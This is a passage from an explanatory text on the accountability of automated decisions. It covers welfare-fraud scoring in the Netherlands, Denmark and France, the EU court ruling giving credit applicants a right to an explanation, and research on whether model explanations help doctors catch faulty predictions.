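A reader who consulted the public register to learn whether Smart Check worked would be misinformed. The entry is marked "out of use" and was last edited in September 2025, but it still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing applications to investigate. The pilot contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) reports that the national register now holds more than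 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a much cruder system, built by the consulting firm Accenture. It scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 inputs, including their age, language skills, psychological problems, relationships and caseworkers' opinions of them. The city investigated people from the highest-scoring 10%, an average of about 1,000 a year.

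Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. In their other investigations, the journalists fought for more than a year to get similar material. According to Amnesty International, they obtained Rotterdam's code only because the city released it by mistake. They found the model was biased against groups including women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. The city's own evaluation had found it only slightly better than picking people at random.

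van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have spotted these biases before using the model, by reading its list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare. They trace a long official suspicion of single mothers and migrant families, and find it again in inputs such as a mother's age at her first child's birth, the number of her children and the time since the city had required her to learn Dutch. Almost none of the inputs they examined has a direct causal connection with fraud.

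Their method needs few resources and no private data, and officials could use it before a model is applied to anybody. It can raise a suspicion but not confirm it. The list they use gives each input's importance, with age at 100 and being a woman at 9.90. These scores show how much a model relies on an input, but not whether the input raises or lowers the risk. The journalists had to run invented people through the model to find that out. Amsterdam's first model was biased even though its inputs looked fairly harmless, so relying on the list alone is also risky.

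Accounts differ on what ended the Rotterdam system. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it was a 2023 exposé, but van Schie and colleagues say the model was in use from roughly 2018 to 2021, before the exposé appeared.

### Denmark

Amnesty International studied Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, with much less access to the models but much more attention to the people they affected. Its researchers describe their work in *How We Did It*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Between May 2022 and April 2024, they reviewed reports and documents on the agency's algorithms and the laws that govern it, filed freedom of information requests, conducted 34 interviews and held two focus groups. They call this approach "socio-technical" because, they argue, technology "cannot be divorced from the institutions that produce and deploy it".

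People with disabilities said that constant checks were damaging their mental health, and one interviewee compared an investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun". No analysis of a model could have revealed this. The agency combined records on residents' homes, families, work, travel and citizenship to decide whom to investigate, and investigators could also use people's social media activity. This surveillance would harm people's mental health even if every flag were correct.

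The researchers also used feature attributions, an ordinary interpretability method. The agency's documents included attributions for Really Single, a Danish model designed to detect people who claim a single person's benefits while living with a partner. These showed that scores for housing and "atypical" residence counted heavily. Danish law doesn't clearly define an atypical living arrangement, so the researchers argued that the model could unfairly target three-generation households, which are common among migrants. Their argument relied on both the attributions and knowledge of how migrants live.

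But the researchers could not establish how often the models wrongly flagged people. The agency refused a joint audit, saying that the data was sensitive and that fraudsters might game the system. It also said that it held no demographic data on the people it had flagged and that it overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Without this data, neither Amnesty International nor the agency can calculate any row of the fairness table that Amsterdam could fill in. The researchers therefore concluded that the system risks discriminating, a weaker finding than the Amsterdam figures showed. Danish officials disputed parts of the findings. Amnesty also suggested that the system amounts to social scoring, which European Union law prohibits.

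### Bans and disclosure in 2026

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration, even where a human makes the final decision. Its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) argues that fraud is too hard to measure for predictions of it to be reliable, and that there is "no technical way to fix societal issues". The full report uses Amsterdam as an example and argues that fairness methods at best spread harm more evenly.

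The evidence on performance favours Amnesty. Amnesty knows of no published evaluation in which a welfare-fraud model predicted well, and the models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam predicted badly. Its claim that such models can never work is harder to prove from a handful of failures. A ban would also leave human screening in place. Amnesty responds that officials should act on concrete signs in a person's own behaviour, not on how much the person resembles past offenders. Amsterdam's caseworkers look for irregularities in the application, which is closer to what Amnesty wants, but the city still found the caseworkers biased.

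Disclosure alone may not stop a system, as the French case shows. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients since 2010, and 32 million people live in the households it covers. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the code and found that low income, unemployment and working while disabled all raised a person's score. Reading the code revealed more than it could have in Amsterdam, because CNAF had put the sensitive facts directly into the formula. The group and its allies, including Amnesty, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system. They also obtained an internal study from 2025 in which CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects. In January 2026 the agency published its current code, a step the campaigners welcomed but called insufficient.

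De Zwart has asked why Amsterdam doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city has taken a small step in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify qualifying requests for tax relief, and a human makes the final decision. Being flagged by this tool helps the applicant, though a mistake could still delay someone's relief.

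Data gathered to help people may be used for other purposes once other officials can see it. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, uses an algorithm to find parents who may later have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found through the algorithm. In 2025 the national auditor found that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the agency was still using the algorithm despite serious criticism from the auditor, and had not entered it in the public register.

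## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation in EU law

Much of what outsiders know about the Danish and French welfare models comes from campaigners who asked for documents and code. People in the European Union can also demand an explanation of an automated decision about themselves. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a woman in Austria was entitled to an explanation after a mobile phone company refused her a contract worth €10 a month. Researchers' methods for explaining models may not be able to produce the kind of explanation she needed.

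### What the credit agency told her

The phone company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that the woman was not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls her CK in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

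CK had received only a score and a statement that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. Even if this was true, it explained almost nothing. She would know that her address counted as much as her age, but not whether her address had raised or lowered her score.

In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, then declined to do so on the ground that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new. CK sued again, this time in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert listed four things:

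- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same mark)

To let CK check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

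The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, yet the phone company had been told that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The agency seems to have produced one result for her and another for its client. If so, even a perfect explanation of the score CK received would have been useless to her, because it was not the score the phone company had been given.

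### What the Court of Justice decided

CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. Where they rely on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

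Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It mentions an explanation of a decision only in a recital, a part of the introductory text that is not binding in the way the articles are. In a 2017 paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that no such right existed.

It was also unclear who had made the decision, because a credit agency could say that it only supplied a number and that its client turned the customer away. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a score now counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

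In CK's case the Court ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and in plain language, even if the calculation is complicated. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two results, the agency must also explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

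The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because most people could not follow either. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The bank that told an applicant she would have got her loan with an income of £45,000 gave this kind of explanation.

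A short explanation in plain language is sensible for most people, but it is harder to check than a formula. The expert in Vienna wanted CK to have the formula so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth. Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone filled in his COMPAS form incorrectly, needed a formula for a similar reason. The Court confirmed that people may check the personal data a company holds on them, but it did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself.

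Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. This is an improvement on Wisconsin, where the vendor kept its formula from the judges as well as the defendant. CK may still never see the scoring formula. Górski reports that national courts applying the GDPR have generally held that people need not receive enough information to recalculate their scores.

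The ruling did not end CK's dispute. The national court still had to decide the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The ruling came more than five years after the first court ruled in CK's favour, and even a full explanation would not have obliged the phone company to give her a contract.

### Two newer rights

Lenders and users of high-risk AI systems now face similar duties under two other EU laws.

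| Law | Decisions covered | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation in charge of the data processing, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
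| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems that a person thinks have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

The credit directive is easier to use than the GDPR because it only requires automated processing to be "involved" in the assessment. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that people refused credit will have to use the directive instead. Article 86 should matter more for decisions such as hiring, particularly where a human makes the final choice and the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions may not apply.

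It is unclear when people can first use Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those used in areas such as hiring and credit, which Article 86 covers, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026. A rejected job applicant could argue that her right already exists, and an employer could reply that it means little until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Until a court settles this, people would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

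The United States has no general right of this kind, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. The federal consumer finance regulator had interpreted this duty to mean that lenders could not excuse themselves by saying their models were too complex to explain. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. A Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027.

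### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = income − 2 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and debt of 10 scores 10, so the bank refuses her. She asks why.

A feature attribution compares the applicant with a baseline, just as the hospital example used the average patient. For a formula this simple, each input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the baseline value, so the result depends on whom the bank treats as typical.

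| | Baseline A | Baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline income and debt | 50 and 8 | 32 and 2 |
| Baseline score | 34 | 28 |
| Share due to income | 30 − 50 = −20 | 30 − 32 = −2 |
| Share due to debt | −2 × (10 − 8) = −4 | −2 × (10 − 2) = −16 |
| Applicant's score | 34 − 20 − 4 = 10 | 28 − 2 − 16 = 10 |

If the bank uses the first baseline, which compares her with people who earn much more than she does, it will tell her that her income was the main problem. If it uses the second, which compares her with people who earn about the same but owe much less, it will tell her that her debt was. Both explanations add up exactly and describe the same formula, and either baseline could be a reasonable choice. But she might look for a better-paid job after hearing the first explanation and pay off a loan after hearing the second.

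The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested has a similar weakness, because the bank can choose which of several true statements to send the applicant. For example, she would have reached 20 with an income of 40, with a debt of 5, or with an income of 36 and a debt of 8.

All these explanations would be just as true at another bank. The applicant's bank chooses which of them to give her, and the formula can't determine that choice.

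### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the people the law is meant to protect. They distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, but a bank that has refused a loan has good reason to prefer one that the customer can't use against it.

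The bank wouldn't need to lie, because it could choose among many plausible explanations. Bordt and colleagues show this in experiments on small public datasets often used for testing. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction, and the methods gave conflicting results about which of the person's characteristics mattered most. In a German credit-risk dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.

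The choice of baseline also made a large difference. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, compares a person with a reference group, or baseline, that somebody has to choose. In an artificial example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues compared one person first with her own group and then with everyone. The attribution moved almost entirely from one characteristic to the other, although neither the model nor the person had changed.

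A company can also influence its explanations through its choice of model. Two models for predicting diabetes made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations for those shared predictions could be quite different. A more worrying test compared a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate with one of the same type that was trained on random labels and so learned nothing about cancer. Their explanations were hard to tell apart.

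An organisation that wants its model to look fair can choose explanations that make it look fair. The experiments show how much scope organisations have to do this, but not how often companies do it. Some probably just use their software's default settings.

Regulators could reduce the problem by prescribing a method and a baseline for each kind of decision, so that a lender could no longer choose the most convenient comparison. The regulator's choice would still be partly arbitrary, but a company with something to hide would not be making it. Bordt and colleagues would probably answer that the company could still adjust the model, which is harder to police.

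They think that most of their criticism doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models, although they know of no research that tests such models when the parties are opponents. The bank's formula suggests that they are right, but even this formula produces conflicting attributions, so a readable model doesn't guarantee an honest summary. An applicant who has the formula can still ignore the bank's summary and work out what would have got her the loan.

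Bordt and colleagues also argue that outside examiners should ignore a company's explanations and test the model directly. To verify an explanation, an examiner needs to be able to run cases through the model, and with that access she can look for discrimination herself. The journalists who investigated Amsterdam's Smart Check worked in much the same way.

### Whether explanation methods can meet the legal duty

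Several papers in 2026 examined whether the usual methods are good enough for the law, and mostly concluded that they are not. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

Górski objects that these methods were made for engineers. Researchers have shown the methods' output to lawyers, including tax lawyers, who found it unlike anything they normally worked with and weren't sure how to interpret it. Averages can also mislead, since a model may give income half the weight across all applicants while one person's refusal depends mostly on her credit history. An appeal court in Amsterdam nevertheless held that a company only has to disclose the overall weights. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing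 useful.

He wants companies to justify their decisions instead. A bank would set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them. He thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a score, in the same way that a judge who relies on an expert witness can't just say that the expert has decided.

A customer would probably find such a letter much more useful than a list of weights. But the bank might write a persuasive justification that had little to do with why it refused. "Equal weighting" was a plain statement about procedure, and it apparently didn't describe the result that led to CK being refused a contract. The Court of Justice asked for the principles *actually* applied, and nobody can tell whether a justification meets that test without looking at what the model did. So justification still depends on some form of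 interpretability, even if the customer never sees it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) reach a similar conclusion more mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, asking what a person could prove with an explanation. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chance of approval. That seems backwards, and she may suspect the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a conflict like this means the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among applicants similar to her. But almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, and this one may still be right about her. Her suspicion could also be mistaken, since common sense about credit is often unreliable.

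They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that the lender's data was wrong. If an applicant can show that the lender recorded her debt as 10 when it was 4, and the model would have approved her with a debt of 4, the lender has no good reason to keep refusing her.

She could also bring evidence that the model never considered. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce dated drafts of her essay, and an applicant with a low income might produce a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence does not increase errors on average, provided the decision-maker uses it as well as possible.

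The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. A lender usually picks one model from many that fit the data about equally well, partly through arbitrary choices such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 35 would approve an applicant while 65 would refuse her. If approval is the correct decision, 65 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 35 are wrong. So a model picked at random had at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. In general, if *a* is the share of models that would approve her, then

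chance of error ≥ min(*a*, 1 − *a*).

The result depends on her data being accurate and on the lender having no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Even then, it doesn't show that refusing her was wrong, but it gives the lender a strong reason to have a person review her case.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence. CK's case clearly supports them on access to personal data, and the right to express a point of view may well cover new evidence too. Their claim that people should learn how a lender's alternative models would have judged them has less support, because the Court of Justice said nothing about models the company didn't use.

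### The evidence that the explainer lacks

All these proposals assume that the organisation that must explain a decision knows how it was made. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that it often doesn't. A decision may depend on a lender's rules, a software supplier's settings, a cloud service and a model from another company. Business systems often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model was running, what thresholds applied or which documents the system retrieved. Suppliers also update their models, so it may be impossible to tell which version was used to refuse a customer.

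After SCHUFA, the GDPR can place the duty to explain on the credit agency, which at least has the formula. The credit directive and Article 86 place it on the lender or the deployer, who may have bought the system and know little about how it works. CK's phone company was in a simple version of this position, since an agency had calculated the score. Górski adds that trade secrets can stop the companies involved from informing one another. Better methods for explaining models don't solve this problem, because they can't be applied to a version of a model that nobody kept. It would help more if buyers insisted on version records and a right to information in their contracts.

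### Contesting a decision

The strongest defence of explanations is that a person may be able to use them to get a decision reviewed, even if she can't prove it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate two uses of an explanation that companies and researchers often treat as one. Recourse is finding out what to change to succeed next time, while contestability is having information that people can use to demand that an organisation revoke or review a past decision.

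Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different information. A woman seeking recourse after a bank rejects her needs to know what she can change, such as her debt. To contest the decision, she may need to know whether the bank would have approved her if she had been a man. If the bank sends her only counterfactuals about things she can change, its explanation may be true but omit the information she needs to contest the decision.

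*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods can never support a real challenge, because someone who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but not of all post-hoc methods. A counterfactual can come from running the model itself on altered data. If changing only an applicant's race would have got them an interview, then the model's answer depended on race.

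Such evidence is hard to obtain. As de Zwart warned in Amsterdam, discrimination may appear only in combinations of characteristics, so someone would have to test those too. A set of *n* yes-or-no characteristics has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five. A company that chooses which results to send can easily leave out a damaging one.

Huang and Grote therefore want the person to choose the questions. She would be able to run a limited number of altered versions of her case through the model, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the system. They give the example of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed after he took personality tests. He could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If so, he would still have needed to show that his condition had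 lowered his result but didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but might not have realised that they mattered unless a case worker told him.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test altered inputs, though they are much more pessimistic than Huang and Grote about ordinary explanations. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, which takes more than an error on a similar input, while Huang and Grote ask only what should trigger a review. An odd explanation may well be enough reason for a human to review the decision and ask for the missing evidence. CK didn't know how the agency had calculated anything, but a good score followed by a refusal was a strong enough sign of error for a court to take seriously.

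Explanations and independent checks may therefore work better together than Bordt and colleagues allow. They are right that an examiner with access to the model has little need for the company's explanations. But examiners can't investigate every refusal, and a person who receives a suspicious explanation can point them to a case worth checking. The trade secret procedure in CK's case already lets a court or authority see what the company won't show the customer. This will help only if the court has the expertise to compare the explanation with the model, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert even to decide what to ask for.

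Sometimes a simpler method works better than any explanation. Huang and Grote imagine a woman, Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but she might receive one about her savings. The bank could find the mistake more reliably by showing her its record and asking whether it is correct.

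Case workers and repeated queries cost much more. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries because people could use them to game the system, and with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. They leave open how much expense is reasonable. A few hours of a case worker's time seems reasonable for a mortgage or a job, but few phone companies would pay for it over a contract worth €10 a month, and most customers would give up long before they reached a court.

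## Model explanations shown to doctors

The phone company had little reason to give CK a useful explanation, because the two wanted different things. Doctors, by contrast, usually want the same thing as the hospital that supplies the software, which is a correct diagnosis. They also have the training to question a prediction and the authority to ignore it. If explaining a model helps anyone catch its mistakes, it should help doctors. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

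### An experiment with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this hope on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They did two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, which are copies of the X-ray with colour over the areas that most influenced the prediction.

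One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps accurately showed this fault by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy with each kind of help was approximately that figure plus the reported change.

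| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians lost eleven percentage points of accuracy when shown the biased models' predictions. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat, but it is very unlikely that they prevented the whole loss.

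These were written cases, and a clinician with a real patient could have ordered another test or asked a colleague. Still, the fault should have been unusually easy to spot. Diagnosing pneumonia from someone's bones is as absurd as the older pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers the risk, and doctors who read that rule knew at once that something was wrong. But a clinician who sees only a patch of colour over a collarbone has to work out that the colour refers to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is therefore basing its diagnosis on age.

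### What the neurosurgeons were missing

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with doctors as well as tests of them, so it gives a better idea of why heatmaps fail. The researchers asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to judge from 25 MRI scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the surgeons gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing a heatmap.

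The surgeons averaged 82.5% on their own. Seeing the model's answers raised this to 87.7%, close to the model's own 88%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain so small that it could be due to chance. The researchers had compared 16 ways of making heatmaps and used the one most faithful to the model, so a poor choice of method probably doesn't explain the small gain. The study may slightly understate the value of heatmaps because surgeons always saw them last, after they had reconsidered once.

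*Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) quotes two of the surgeons. One said that if you ask which part of a car gets it moving, the answer should be the accelerator, but the heatmap was like a picture of the dashboard with a little red on several buttons. This surgeon had wondered whether the red on one scan meant central necrosis, a feature that helps doctors grade a tumour, but the heatmap had left more necrosis elsewhere in the brain uncoloured. The surgeon decided that the maps "were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything". The other surgeon could see which areas the heatmap highlighted but not why they mattered.

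The surgeons needed the name of the feature the model had used and a reason why it pointed to one tumour grade over the other. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh note that colouring the legs in a photograph of a bee is enough, because anyone can see that they are legs. But a region of a brain scan could matter for its brightness, its shape or what lies inside it. In an earlier study, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons expected heatmaps to pick out features inside the tumour and to show which of several types of MRI image had mattered.

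The heatmaps also did not reliably show when the model was wrong. Surgeons scored each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matched their judgement. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues published examples in which one heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.13 and another for a wrong prediction averaged 4.13.

This last omission probably matters most, and some arithmetic shows why. When a surgeon and the model disagree about which of two grades is correct, exactly one of them is right. Let *D* be the surgeon's accuracy alone, *g* the share of scans that only the model gets right, and *b* the share that only she gets right. Suppose she gives way to the model on a fraction *u* of the scans that only the model gets right, and on a fraction *v* of those that only she gets right. Then

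her final accuracy = *D* + *u* × *g* − *v* × *b*.

If a doctor is as likely to accept a model's answer when only she is right as when only the model is right, her accuracy with the model will fall somewhere between her own unaided accuracy and the model's. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 scans, she would be right on 825 by herself. Only the model is right on another 115, and only she is right on 60, so the model is right on 880 (825 + 115 − 60). If she always accepts the model's answer, she will also be right on 880. If she accepts it on 80% of the 115 but only 20% of the 60, she will be right on 905 (825 + 92 − 12), more than either would alone.

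To help a doctor use a model well, an explanation has to make her more likely to defer to the model when it is right than when it is wrong. Heatmaps apparently did not do this for surgeons. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh report that after seeing them, surgeons were as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse. A doctor who defers indiscriminately to a badly biased model gets worse, because the cases where she is right and the model is wrong outnumber the cases where she is wrong and the model is right.

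### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often 46 physicians adopted a language model's right and wrong answers. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had been right adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time with a citation, compared with 8% without one. A citation doesn't explain how the model works, and the answers with citations may have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the difference is so large that the citations themselves probably persuaded physicians of wrong answers as well as right ones.

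Explanations in ordinary language had a weaker effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

Clinicians react very differently to model explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data, cut it to 14.3 days, but with so few participants this further drop could be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about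 them beforehand predicted which ones. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, so they may have had some sense of whether the explanations helped them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered them useful for their work. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made the problem worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies with bad results, clinicians agreed with 86% of the classifications that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

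The review does not pool the results into a single estimate, and about two-thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians. Its count of 23 studies with better diagnostic accuracy also overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes the study of neurosurgeons, whose improvement came almost entirely from the model's predictions. The review describes one real-time deployment among its eight most reliable studies. In that deployment, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

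Some designs seem to work. The two studies with good results on safety used methods meant to make doctors think again. One added deliberate friction, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as a court would. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study that varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

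The effect of explanations may also depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which lay people who saw explanations deferred more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Less experienced users, who may benefit most from good explanations, may therefore also be the most easily misled by bad ones.

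*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. This fits the case of the neurosurgeons, who had to grade the tumour again from scratch to check a coloured brain scan. The paper also cites studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was more common among clinicians, and did more damage, than accepting bad advice. In a hospital where this is true, an explanation that only made the advice more persuasive could still help patients if the model was accurate.

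### Who uses explanations

Doctors might get better explanations if researchers and companies designed them for doctors. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh quote a 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that most explanation tools in use were for engineers debugging their own models, not for the people those models affect. They also quote a 2024 study by Okolo and Lin of 12 practitioners working on AI for social good in the Global South. Many of those who used explanation methods said they did so mainly to help get their papers published.

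Model explanations are a good tool for debugging. An engineer who noticed that a pneumonia model was relying on bones could fix it before it reached a hospital, whereas with heatmaps each doctor would have to notice the problem while treating a patient. Jabbour's results are a good reason to rely on engineers rather than doctors to catch such faults, although engineers can miss them too. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were ineffective at finding misleading correlations of this kind.

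Publication is harder to defend as a motive, because a journal may accept a heatmap that no doctor has tried to use. Twelve practitioners are too few to show how common the motive is. But Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh also cite a review of 312 papers that proposed explanation methods, and a third of those papers had no rigorous evaluation, either by measurement or with users.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, most of them data scientists. Interviewees described interpretability as a negotiation among colleagues, in which those who build a model, those who try to break it and those who use its results compare their ideas of how it works. Explanations help them trust one another as well as the model. This supports the critics' view that an explanation's value depends on the organisation around it. It also suggests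 why the people a model judges may get little from explanations, since nothing guarantees them a part in the negotiation.

### Choosing the explanations people like

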